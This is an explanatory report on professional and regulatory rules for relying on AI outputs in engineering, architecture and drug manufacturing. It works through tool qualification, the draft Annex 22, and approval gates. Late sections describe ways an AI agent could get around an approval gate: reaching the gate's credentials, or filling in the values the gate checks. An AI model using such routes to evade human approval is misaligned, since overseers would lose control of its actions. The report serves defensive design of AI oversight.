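Mississippi has a binding rule for architects that names AI. Under the text in the Mississippi State Board of Architecture's *Proposed Rule Revisions* (2025), architects may not delegate critical decisions to AI and must keep control of all design decisions. The rule took effect on 8 June 2026, according to the board's *New Rules* (2026). Unlike Florida's rule, which determines who is responsible for a result, it restricts how architects may reach one. The clause does not define "critical", so its scope depends largely on how the board applies it.

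The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), to which the US licensing boards belong, adopted a position statement on AI in 2025. It calls for independent checks before anyone acts on an output, and for clear documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions. Although the statement uses "must" several times, it is advisory. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to licensees in January 2026, and the covering letter, in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), notes that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. NCEES recommends that boards write their own rules or guidelines. CLARB's *Highlights from the January 2026 ICOR Leadership Meeting* (2026) reports a joint statement by regulators of the US design professions, which takes the same general position that AI cannot replace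 professional judgement or accountability.

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors decided that it needed no new rules for AI. Its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) points engineers to the existing binding rules on sealed work, competence and confidentiality, and tells them to review AI outputs for completeness and accuracy. North Carolina expects more, because its engineers must direct the work while it is in progress. An engineer who works in both states should therefore follow North Carolina's rule.

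Canadian guidance also varies. *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), from Alberta's regulator, APEGA, is general advice, but any AI results in professional documents are subject to a binding standard on authenticating and validating those documents. APEGA tells engineers to treat AI results like those from software, calculators or lookup tables. This comparison overstates the reliability of language models, which can produce different answers to the same question on different days.

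In its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, expects closer human review and more independent checking when engineers cannot inspect a tool's logic or training data. Although the document is a guideline, an engineer who ignores it could face discipline and could not blame the software in defence. An engineer who wants to know whether a document is binding should therefore find out what happens to people who ignore it, because the word "must" is a poor guide.

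### The engineer who reviewed designs "at a high level"

The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) applied responsible charge to AI in an advisory opinion, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. A client had hired an environmental engineer, Engineer A, to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had retired, so Engineer A used AI for both jobs, including an unfamiliar drafting tool that was new to the market.

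Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, but gave the design documents only a cursory review. The client thought the report read as if two people had written it but was otherwise satisfied with it. The client found that the designs had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

| Question | Ruling | Main reasons |
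|---|---|---|
| Was it ethical to create the report with AI, given the thorough check? | Partly | Engineer A was competent and checked the content, but shared the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations |
| Was it ethical to create the design documents with AI, given a review at a high level? | No | Using the tool was acceptable, but Engineer A failed to maintain responsible charge over it and its output before sealing the documents |
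| Did Engineer A have to tell the client about the AI? | No, unless the contract required it | No universal guideline requires disclosure, though engineers should consider it when AI plays a significant role |

NSPE defines responsible charge as active involvement from conception to completion. Reviewing documents after they are prepared, without involvement in the design, does not qualify. A strict reading of this definition would also count against the report, which the AI system drafted and Engineer A then checked. The board nevertheless found that the report had remained under Engineer A's direction and control, because of the thorough review and the changes that followed.

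The opinion's comparison with an intern helps reconcile the two findings. An engineer gives an intern guidelines and constraints before the work starts, then challenges the result. In the pipe example, the engineer would choose the data, the code edition and the decision rule before running the AI system.

Some of the board's reasoning is weaker. It treated entering the client's data into an open-source AI interface as equivalent to making them public. But open-source software can run on an engineer's own computer, so whether the data become public depends on where they are sent. The board also concluded in its discussion that AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure, yet it finally ruled that disclosure was not required. Other bodies are stricter. PEGNL requires disclosure when AI materially influences a deliverable, and the surveyors' standard by Pullinger and Rowlands requires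 firms to tell clients in writing before using AI in this way.

### When spot checks and a 95% claim fall short

Suppose Engineer A had checked a few details closely instead of skimming the whole design. *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering* (Naser, 2026), an article in *Structure* magazine, describes a similar case in which two imaginary project files contain identical steel connections for a mid-rise building and differ only in how the engineer used and documented machine learning.

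In the first file, the engineer uses a model for preliminary sizing, confirms its results with hand calculations where simple formulas exist, and calculates conservative upper and lower bounds elsewhere. The engineer also records the reason for every departure from the model's recommendations and lists the steel grades, connection types and frames the model covers. Another engineer could redo the design from this file without the model.

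In the second file, the engineer types the building's geometry and loads into a vendor's web portal and copies the resulting connections into the construction documents. The file contains screenshots, a few random spot checks that generally agree with the portal, the vendor's claim of 95% reliability, and its contract, which limits the vendor's liability and disclaims fitness for particular purposes.

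Naser doesn't give the number of connections, so this example assumes 400, of which the engineer checks 6 at random. If the vendor's "95% reliability" means that 5% of the connections are wrong, the building has 20 wrong connections, and there is a 73% chance that the checks find none of them. At 95% confidence, six checks with no errors would be consistent with an error rate of almost 40%. Supporting the vendor's figure at the same confidence would take nearly 60 checks, all with no errors.

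The claim is also ambiguous. It could refer to the share of connections with adequate strength, the share of predicted forces within some tolerance, or the model's accuracy on the vendor's own test buildings, none of which is the probability that this building's connections will hold.

Conservative bounds are more useful because they can cover every connection and do not depend on the model's accuracy. Suppose the model predicts a force of 180 kilonewtons, and a simplified method shows that the force cannot exceed 220. A connection with a capacity of 240 is then strong enough for that force even if the model's prediction is wrong.

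Naser argues that courts could also treat the two files differently. With the first, a court would ask whether the engineer met the standard of care, which is the skill and diligence of competent professionals in similar circumstances, and the engineer's liability insurance would apply. The second file makes the design look like a product that the engineer merely passed on. Claimants could then argue for strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, and accuse the engineer of "plan stamping", or sealing work without controlling it. This prediction is uncertain because Naser cites no court decision on such a design, but six spot checks would be inadequate under either theory.

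### The Purolea case

The drug manufacturer that FDA warned about its AI-written records had done even less checking. The warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), is dated 2 April 2026 and followed an FDA inspection of the factory in October 2025. The company, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes.

The AI-written specifications, procedures and production records set out how to make and check each product, but the company had failed to review them for accuracy and compliance with manufacturing rules. It had also distributed drugs without process validation, the evidence that a manufacturing process consistently yields a product of the required quality. When investigators pointed this out, the company said it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent's output had never included it.

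FDA did not accept this excuse, because the law places the duty on the manufacturer. The reply also shows why an approver needs to know the rules independently. Someone could have checked every sentence in the AI-written documents, found them all correct and still not noticed that process validation was missing.

The company had already stopped production. If it resumes, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear AI output. Federal rules make that unit responsible for approving or rejecting specifications and procedures, so a production manager's signature would not be enough.

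Most of the letter has nothing to do with AI. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the factory. The company had released drugs without testing them for microbes and relied on suppliers' certificates without confirming that the suppliers' tests were reliable. It had not adequately tested ingredients at risk of a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere. The quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. FDA had never approved the shingles and herpes products.

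A company with these problems could have issued bad specifications even without AI, so the case is weak evidence that AI makes drug factories less safe. It is better evidence that FDA holds manufacturers as responsible for AI-written documents as for any others.

### What a written reliability decision contains

FDA's letter requires clearance but does not describe what the record of it should contain. Pullinger and Rowlands are more specific. When their standard requires a surveyor to make a written decision about an AI output's reliability, the decision must include:

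- any relevant assumptions
- the main concerns about reliability, including the reliability of the underlying data
- the reason for each concern
- whether anything could lessen it
- the effect of the concerns on the output's overall reliability, with a conclusion on whether the surveyor can reasonably use it for its intended purpose

RICS requires a named and suitably qualified surveyor to prepare or supervise the decision and accept responsibility for the output's use. If the surveyor concludes that the output is unsuitable, the client must receive that conclusion in writing, with the reasoning or a summary of it. These requirements are mandatory, whereas RICS uses "should" for best practice, from which a surveyor may depart if an alternative works at least as well.

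The main concern with the illustrative 5-year recommendation would be the untested uncertainty of the corrosion rate. The earlier reading could have eased that concern, but it indicates a higher rate, so the recommendation would be unsuitable for setting the inspection date. The pipe would still have no inspection date, because a reliability decision covers only whether to use an output. The plant also needs someone with the right authority to decide what to do about the pipe.

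### The finished record for the pipe

The illustrative record below combines the evidence, the reliability decision and the approval. It uses invented names and identifiers.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | By what date must someone measure this wall again? |
| Measurement result | 8.0 mm, expanded uncertainty 0.3 mm (coverage factor 2); gauge UT-14, certificate C-2291 |
| Requirement | At least 6.0 mm, from the code calculation; design data sheet, revision 3 |
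| Model output | Corrosion rate of 0.20 mm a year, stated standard uncertainty 0.06; "Inspect in 5 years" |
| Provenance record | AI run 0417, with inputs, model versions, prompt, tool results and hash of the reply |
| Confidence | No test results support the stated 0.06. With twice that uncertainty, 5 years would fail the plant's 95% rule |
| Limits | Carbon steel, current feedstock, 40 to 80 °C; excludes cracks, welds and the outer surface |
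| Independent check | 9.4 mm at the same spot five years ago, so 0.28 mm a year (standard uncertainty 0.04) and a remaining life of 7.1 years |
| Review | J. Lindqvist proposed an interval before seeing the AI system's, then checked the sources and the arithmetic |
| Reliability decision | The 5-year recommendation is unsuitable for setting the date |
| Approver | R. Mensah, inspection engineer, under the plant's written delegation for process piping |
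| Decision | Inspect within 3.5 years of the 8.0 mm reading |
| Reasons | The wall has lost metal faster than the model predicted. Half the remaining life is 3.6 years, rounded down. At 0.28 mm a year, 7.0 mm will remain, with about a 0.01% chance of less than 6.0 mm |
| Conditions | Feedstock, pressure and temperature range stay the same. R. Mensah hears of any planned change beforehand and confirms the conditions every 12 months. A new reading or code edition triggers a review |

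The rejected recommendation stays in the record because it shows that the approver had the power to change the AI system's answer and used it. The 3.5-year inspection interval runs from the date of the reading because the wall kept corroding during the review. If the interval started at an approval three months later, the wall would lose another 0.07 mm before the inspection.

A reader must also be able to confirm that the named person approved the decision. Evans reports that fraudulent use of engineers' seals is rising across the United States, often with real licence numbers on work sold through freelancer websites. Evans also reports that people have used AI to create fraudulent documents. An image of a seal is easy to copy, so the approver should sign the record digitally.

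Changes to an approval need the same care. In another of Naser's thought experiments, sensors in an office building produce a daily index of stress around its columns. Staff must call the engineer when the index passes 0.65 during a large event or while heavy equipment is on the floor. After some false alarms, the engineer emails them that the threshold is now 0.70 but does not repeat the special conditions. A conference with heavy displays then pushes the index to 0.68, and nobody calls. When a formal revision keeps the special conditions, the staff call. If R. Mensah later changes the pipe's interval, the new approval should restate every condition that still applies.

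### Does a signature only assign blame?

Raybon (2025), in *Regulation in the AI Era*, asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something that an algorithm produced, and who is responsible if the design fails. Raybon directs Florida's engineering board, whose 1993 rule already makes the engineer responsible. A sceptic could say that a signature only assigns responsibility. It cannot correct a pipe that is too thin, and the person who signs may have little influence over the model or the deadline.

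The prospect of blame is supposed to make people check before they sign. In Mississippi, for example, an architect guilty of plan stamping normally faces at least a suspension and a $2,500 fine. The threat of punishment can work only if the architect or engineer has the time and knowledge to check and the freedom to refuse. Without those, a heavier penalty would mostly discourage people from taking the job.

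Insurance can remove a firm's financial reason to check carefully. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful check costs $200 and cuts the chance of a $5 million loss from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. The check reduces the expected loss by $400, from $500 to $100, so it is worth doing for a firm that would bear the whole loss. If insurance pays everything above the first $50,000, the check saves the firm only $4, and the firm would have no financial reason to make it unless the insurer provided one.

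Legal 500 reports that professional liability insurers are examining how design firms use AI, and may ask a firm to explain how it checks AI-assisted work and provide evidence that it does. It also advises firms to look for policy exclusions that affect such work. If cover or premiums depend on evidence of checking, the $200 check becomes worthwhile again. The article gives no figures for premiums or claims, so the strength of this incentive is unclear.

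A good record helps a firm to answer an insurer or a court, but Legal 500 stresses that it does not guarantee protection from liability. Compensation also cannot undo a death caused by a leak. Liability may fall on the wrong party, because a contract like the one in Naser's second file could leave the engineer's side to pay for the model's faults, even though the supplier knows most about them. Pullinger and Rowlands require surveying firms to ask suppliers in writing about the type and extent of their liability before buying a system, and engineering companies could do the same.

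Employers share the responsibility. PEGNL requires firms to set policies on approved tools, provide training and audit their AI systems, so a firm that gave its engineers no time to check is not excused because an individual signed. In North Carolina, if someone overrules an engineer's judgement and endangers the public, the engineer must warn the employer, the client and any appropriate regulator.

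A sceptic may claim that an engineer's signature gives no real control over the decision. An auditor can test this at a particular plant by finding out what happened the last few times an engineer refused to sign. If the engineer got another wall reading or a shorter inspection interval, the signature gave real control. If a manager found someone else to sign, the evidence supports the sceptic's claim at that plant.

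## Letting software or a certified process act on an output

R. Mensah's approval covers one date for one pipe. Suppose the same illustrative plant lets software set dates for thousands of pipes and write them into the maintenance system without anyone reading them. Nobody can then catch a wrong date before it takes effect, so the evidence must exist before the software runs and cover every date it might set. Someone with authority still decides, but approves a class of outputs, such as dates from version 2.3 of the corrosion model for carbon steel pipes within the tested range.

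### Evidence for a whole class of outputs

Software must detect and refuse any case outside the class. Refusal can matter more than accuracy. In an invented example, the software sets 10,000 dates a year. Of these, 9,200 are for pipes within the tested range, where 0.1% of dates are wrong, and 800 are for pipes outside it, where 20% are wrong.

| | Wrong dates released in a year | Dates left for engineers |
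|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 169 | 0 |
| Software refuses cases outside the range | 9 | 800 |
| No refusals, but half the error rate within the range | 165 | 0 |

At half an hour each, the refused cases would take engineers 400 hours a year. The plant also has to decide whether it can tolerate nine wrong dates a year, even if 0.1% sounds low. If one of the nine could kill someone, the plant needs a narrower class or another safeguard.

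### How tool qualification works

Safety standards have dealt with this problem for decades, because compilers (programs that turn source code into machine code) and automatic test programs produce more output than anyone can read. Tool qualification is the evidence a standard demands before a tool's output may replace or reduce other checks. A team typically works through these steps:

1. State what the tool is for, which version and settings the team will use, and which checks people will skip because of it.
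2. Work out whether a fault in the tool could put an error into the product or only leave an existing error undetected.
3. Identify what else would catch the error.
4. Look up the level of confidence that the standard requires.
5. Produce the evidence for that level.
6. Lock the version and settings, and reassess the tool when either changes.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, bases a tool confidence level (TCL) on the tool's possible impact and the chance of preventing or detecting its errors.

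| | High chance of catching the tool's error | Medium chance | Low or unknown chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The tool can neither introduce nor miss a safety-related error** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **The tool can introduce or miss one** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. To qualify a tool at the other levels, the team can use experience with the tool, an assessment of how the supplier developed it, tests of the tool, or proof that the supplier followed a safety standard. For the most safety-critical functions, ISO 26262 recommends the last two most strongly.

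Aviation uses DO-178C for airborne software and DO-330 for the tools that help produce it. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that a tool needs qualification when a team intends to rely on its output without full manual verification. The tool qualification level (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest, depends on what the tool can do wrong and how severe a failure of the airborne software could be.

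| Worst effect of a software failure | The tool can insert an error | The tool can only miss an error, but the team also drops other checks because of it | The tool can only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (level A) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Hazardous (level B) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Major (level C) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Minor (level D) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down chemical plants, sorts software tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can end up in the running software. A T2 tool, such as a test program, can miss a defect but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the running software. The class does not depend on later checks, so it is easier to assign than an ISO 26262 level but less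 informative about the remaining risk.

These tool rules come from ISO 26262 (2018 edition), IEC 61508 (2010 edition), DO-178C (2011) and DO-330 (2011). Committees have been working on new editions of the ISO and IEC standards, so a team should check which edition its contract specifies.

### Classifying an AI coding assistant

*Generation and Verification* (2026) describes an AI assistant that can generate, edit and verify code for car software at AUMOVIO, an automotive supplier. The researchers tested it on 822 held-out functions and compared its code with production code that people had written before the assistant existed. Automatic checkers scored both by searching for text patterns that break the company's coding rules.

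The table classifies two of the assistant's functions. The aviation row is hypothetical, since the assistant is for cars.

| Standard | Generating code | Verifying code |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Can introduce an error. TCL1 if later checks would very probably catch it, TCL3 if nobody can show that they would | Can miss an error. TCL1 to TCL3, again depending on later checks |
| DO-178C and DO-330 | Can insert an error. TQL-1 for level A software, unless the team fully verifies the code | Can miss an error. TQL-5, or TQL-4 for level A software if the team also drops other checks |
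| IEC 61508 | T3 | T2 |

The ISO 26262 row gives companies an incentive to assume that their reviewers catch errors reliably, because a company whose engineers review and test every generated function as thoroughly as handwritten code can argue for TCL1 and avoid qualification. But people often miss errors in automated output, so the company should measure its reviewers' catch rate before relying on that argument. The pattern checkers cannot replace careful review, because they can find a forbidden construct but not a function that follows every rule and applies the brakes at the wrong speed.

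Qualifying the assistant itself to TQL-1 would be much harder, because its developers would have to specify, document and verify it about as rigorously as the flight software. A large language model probably could not meet that standard, since nobody can trace its billions of weights to written requirements. It is more practical to let the assistant write the code and to verify that code with conventional tools and tests, much as Lean's small kernel checks a proof regardless of what wrote it.

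The checker may then need qualification. *ESBMC* (2026) lists what DO-330 would require of ESBMC, a program that uses formal methods to search software for errors. The requirements include a description of what the tool should do and cover, a plan for verifying it, a process for reporting and resolving faults, and controls that keep developers on the qualified version.

Qualifying one tool can also leave open the most important question, whether the model's output is correct. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a machine-learning model that estimates a helicopter's weight. The engineers specify part of the software in a design program and turn it into code with a qualified generator, which lets them skip separate checks that data and control flow through the code as designed. The generator's qualification does not show that the estimated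 weight is right, which depends on the training data and on tests against real helicopters.

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) similarly notes that fixing a tool's versions, inputs and settings makes its outputs repeatable but does not validate the tool, and that validation evidence alone does not formally qualify it.

### When a qualified tool changes

A qualification applies to one version of a tool in one setting. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a team may reuse a qualified tool without qualifying it again if its version, required level, documentation, requirements and operating environment stay the same. If the tool changes, the team must analyse which evidence still holds and renew the rest. The applicant must prove that the change does not affect the link between the tool's output and the certification objectives.

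Tool qualification is demanding even for conventional software. *ESBMC* notes an acute tension between rapid development and DO-330, because each release that changes the tool's capabilities may require requalification. A team that wants to qualify a hosted AI model should therefore first check that it can keep using a fixed version.

### Aviation's rules for machine learning

Under DO-178C, engineers write requirements and then code that meets them. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, so aviation needs additional rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal for detailed AI specifications in November 2025. A joint working group of EUROCAE and SAE, which write aviation standards in Europe and the United States, has been preparing a matching industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

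*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (September 2025) described the standard as still in development and expected to be accepted by regulators as a way of showing compliance. The standard uses a W-shaped process, which is two V-shaped processes in a row. In the first, engineers design and validate the model. In the second, they implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify that implementation, relying as far as possible on existing standards such as DO-178C. The split is useful because a model that performs well on a developer's computer can perform differently on a small processor with less precise arithmetic.

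### Draft Annex 22

Drug regulators have proposed six pages of rules that cover the model, the people who use it and later changes. The rules, called Annex 22, would be added to the European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines. The text is available as *Annex 22* from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body of inspectorates. It covers critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

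The annex would not apply to pipes, but its main requirements transfer easily to the illustrative corrosion model.

| Draft requirement | Equivalent for the corrosion model |
|---|---|
| The model is frozen and does not learn during use | Version 2.3 stays the same until someone approves a successor |
| It is deterministic, so identical inputs give identical outputs | The same pipe data always give 0.20 mm a year |
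| Its acceptance criteria are at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces | It predicts wall loss at least as well as the plant's engineers do |
| Its developers have had no access to the test data | Tests use pipes that supplied no training data, from files the developers cannot open |
| The system logs a confidence score during testing, and very low scores may lead to "undecided" | A very uncertain rate produces no date, and an engineer takes over |
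| The model, its system and the surrounding process are under change control | A new version, gauge or feedstock leads to a decision on retesting, with written reasons if nobody retests |
| Someone regularly monitors performance and looks for drift in the inputs | The plant compares predictions with later readings, and current temperatures and water content with the tested range |

The acceptance rule requires the error rate of the human process being automated, which most organisations have never measured, according to Drapeau (2026) in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*. Even with that baseline, small tests cannot settle the comparison between the model and the human process. Suppose inspectors catch 95% of defective vials and a model catches 96 of 100. The model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to 99%, so the test does not show that the model is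 at least as good.

The draft also allows companies to test a model less if a person makes the final decision. The company must then include that person's responsibility in the documented intended use and monitor their training and consistency. Depending on how critical the process is, someone may have to review every output.

Monitoring outputs over time can find errors that reviewing them one at a time misses. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant's article in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a drug company that used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations (departures from approved procedures). Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that one site had only low and medium ratings. The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site,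 but this site packaged products. The model relied on words such as "sterile", and without them it rated the site's events too low, including some that should have been high-risk.

The pattern was visible only across many ratings. Suppose 10% of deviations at comparable sites are high-risk. A single low rating is unremarkable, but the chance of 50 deviations in a row without a high-risk one is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site missing from its training data. A rule that made the tool refuse site codes missing from that data would have prevented the errors.

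When a model's predictions determine inspection dates, monitoring its accuracy is slow, because engineers can check a prediction only by measuring the pipe wall again. Early warning has to come from monitoring the model's inputs. A daily check of feedstock and temperature can show, years before the next measurement, that a pipe has left the range in which the model was tested.

### The exclusion of language models

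The draft does not cover models that learn during use or give varying outputs, and says they should not be used in critical applications. It also advises against using generative AI and large language models in critical applications, but allows them in non-critical work if qualified people take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

Industry's main objection is that the draft sorts models by technology instead of risk. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) asked regulators to allow language models and adaptive models in critical applications when a company has evaluated them rigorously and can justify their use. It also argued that the division into "critical" and "non-critical" is too crude, that the draft never explains "direct impact", and that a graded scheme like FDA's would be better.

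The objection has merit because a model can be consistent without being accurate. A deterministic model can make the same mistake at every packaging site, and varied wording doesn't prevent a model from having a low, well-measured error rate. A company could also run a language model with fixed weights on its own computers, using settings that make its outputs repeatable. The draft would exclude that model by name even though it could meet both of the draft's technical conditions.

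Drapeau gives better reasons for caution by applying the draft's controls to language models. A company cannot prove that its test cases were not in training data it has never seen. The draft's other controls are hard to meet because of the problems already described: unfaithful explanations, unreliable confidence and unannounced changes to hosted models.

Some of these problems have partial solutions. A company can test with records created after the supplier finished training the model, and the draft accepts test data captured after training. The company can also compare the model's stated confidence with outcomes, and keep a downloadable model frozen. Getting a model to explain its outputs faithfully remains an unsolved problem. A complete exclusion therefore seems too broad, but excluding any model that the manufacturer cannot hold at a fixed version is sensible, because test results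 may no longer apply after an unseen update.

Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported in April that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had finished reviewing comments on the draft text. Brendan Cuddy of EMA, who chairs its inspectors' working group, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafting group would decide whether the text could focus on a model's impact and how to reduce its risks, instead of on whether the model is deterministic or probabilistic.

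EMA held a workshop on the subject on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open day for experts and a closed day for the drafting group. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* include whether guardrails can reliably stop invented data, how to keep them effective when the model changes, and whether some critical decisions should be off limits to the model whatever the safeguards. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from industry associations. These speakers know the factories well, but the associations' members also want looser rules, so the drafting group has reason to look for evidence elsewhere too.

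In February, EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 comments on the draft annex and expected to publish the final version by the end of the year. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027 as the new date. The annex was still a draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online, so its proposed exclusion may change.

### A gate for the inspection date

Whatever the regulators decide, a plant can limit what an AI system may change. With an approval gate, the AI system proposes an action, and a conventional program uses fixed rules to allow or block it. In the illustrative plant, the AI system can write a proposal, but only the gate has a password for the maintenance system.

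The gate makes three kinds of check:

- Required fields: the proposal identifies the pipe, the readings, the code calculation and the model version, and the gate fetches each value from its original record.
- Limits: the gate recalculates the remaining life, using the higher of the predicted and measured corrosion rates, and applies the plant's 95% rule.
- Approval: a named person with the delegated power has approved exactly this proposal, and the conditions of the approval still hold.

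The table shows the results for the AI system's 5-year proposal and for the approved interval.

| Check | 5 years | 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Both wall readings and the code limit match their records | Fail: the 9.4 mm reading is missing | Pass |
| Interval is at most half the remaining life (3.6 years) | Fail | Pass |
| Wall thickness that the plant can be 95% sure of on the date is at least 6.0 mm | Pass, at 6.05 mm | Pass, at 6.57 mm |
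| Valid approval | Fail: none exists | Pass: R. Mensah |
| Result | Date unchanged, proposal goes to an engineer | Gate writes the new date |

The gate contains no AI, so an engineer can read its rules and test each one with proposals that should fail. R. Mensah could approve the rules for a defined class of pipes instead of signing for every pipe. The gate would then check that each pipe belongs to the class and that the approval is still valid.

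If new readings show faster corrosion, the existing inspection date may already be too late, so leaving it unchanged is not always safe. The gate should therefore require fewer checks to move an inspection earlier and the full set to postpone one. An unnecessary early inspection costs money, but it does not leave a thin wall in service.

### Guarded commits

Many systems record an approval in one place and carry out the action in another. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out that the log entry "Alice approved" leaves out what she approved. Their design stores the approval, with the evidence the reviewer saw, in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. A separate program, the only one with the password for the action, checks the ledger immediately before the action is carried out. The action goes ahead only if four conditions hold.

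| Condition | Illustrative pipe |
|---|---|
| The steps that actually ran included the required approval | An urgent request cannot take a route that skips R. Mensah |
| The decision used the same version of the rules, and the same state of the ledger, as the pending action | An approval under last year's 90% rule does not satisfy this year's 95% rule |
| The item matches the hash of what the person approved, including any edits | Changing "3.5 years" to "5 years" afterwards blocks the action |
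| Any reused or automatic approval passes its own tests and gets a new record | An earlier approval counts only if the relevant facts match and the approver still has the power |

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of the design on 271,035 recorded traces from code changes written by AI agents, machine translations for Wikipedia and suggestions to writers. They replayed the traces and estimated how many human reviews the system could have skipped by reusing earlier decisions or applying automatic rules. They then compared the system's decisions with the ones people made at the time.

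| Type of work | Traces | Reviews skipped | Skipped reviews in which the person had decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 8.5% | about 1% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 25.0% | about 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | about 38% |

Much of the disagreement on translations came from one rule, which skipped review for short passages on low-risk subjects if they passed terminology and structure checks. People had decided differently in about 63% of the additional cases that this rule let through. In some of these cases, they had smoothed awkward wording or moved phrases, which the rule did not check. The ledger showed which rule was responsible, and a company could use such a record to withdraw a bad rule quickly. However, disagreement is not always an error, since two competent translators may prefer different sentences.

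The researchers tested the first condition on 999 artificial workflows, and the software accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. They did not test the design in live use or compare it with a working approval system. The check on an approver's authority is among the most important for engineering, but they could test it only with invented data because none of the public traces contained proof of the reviewers' credentials. The results show that the records can support such a gate, but not how well it would resist mistakes or deliberate bypassing in a plant.

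The design also fails if the AI agent can reach the password. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that some coding agents can typically reach the user's credentials when they run commands. Such an agent could change the target system without sending a request through the gate.

### How gates fail

A gate can work as designed and still let a bad decision through if the AI system supplies the information the gate checks. Suppose the form for the illustrative pipe has a required field, "Earlier readings considered", and the language model fills in "Yes". The field is complete, so the gate passes it. If the gate also takes the corrosion rate from the proposal, it calculates a remaining life of 10 years and accepts the 5-year interval. The gate should fetch such values itself, or leave the field to a person. A gate also cannot detect a missing field that nobody thought to require, much as Purolea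 overlooked process validation because process validation had never appeared in its AI system's output.

An approval may no longer apply when the facts it was based on change. If R. Mensah approved a 3.5-year interval for the current feedstock, a hash of the document will still match after the feedstock changes. The gate therefore needs a current feedstock code from the plant's control system as well as the document. Reusing approvals for similar pipes is also risky if "similar" is defined too broadly. If the software rounds wall thicknesses to the nearest millimetre before comparing cases, a 7.6 mm wall would match the approved 8.0 mm wall. With the same limit and a rate of 0.28 mm a year, half the thinner wall's remaining life is 2.9 years, so the reused interval would be about eight months too long.

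Model updates can undo the tests behind a gate even when they improve the average. Suppose that 80% of a plant's pipes are straight and 20% have bends, and that a new version of the model changes the share of unacceptable predictions as follows:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Straight pipes | 4% | 1% |
| Bends | 5% | 12% |
| All pipes | 4.2% | 3.2% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise the new version as more accurate, even though it is more than twice as likely to be wrong about a bend. The gate should block any version the plant has not tested, and the tests should report results for each type of pipe separately. If the supplier can change a hosted model without changing its version name, the plant should regularly repeat a set of questions, and the gate should stop automatic changes when the answers shift by more than an agreed margin.

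An update can affect the reviewers' competence too. Drapeau argues that reviewers are qualified for a particular system, version and task, and should be reassessed if any of these changes. A reviewer who has learned that the old model underestimates corrosion at bends may look in the wrong place if the new one fails at welds. The plant can repeat its seeded-error test with the new version's known errors before the gate accepts that reviewer's approvals again.
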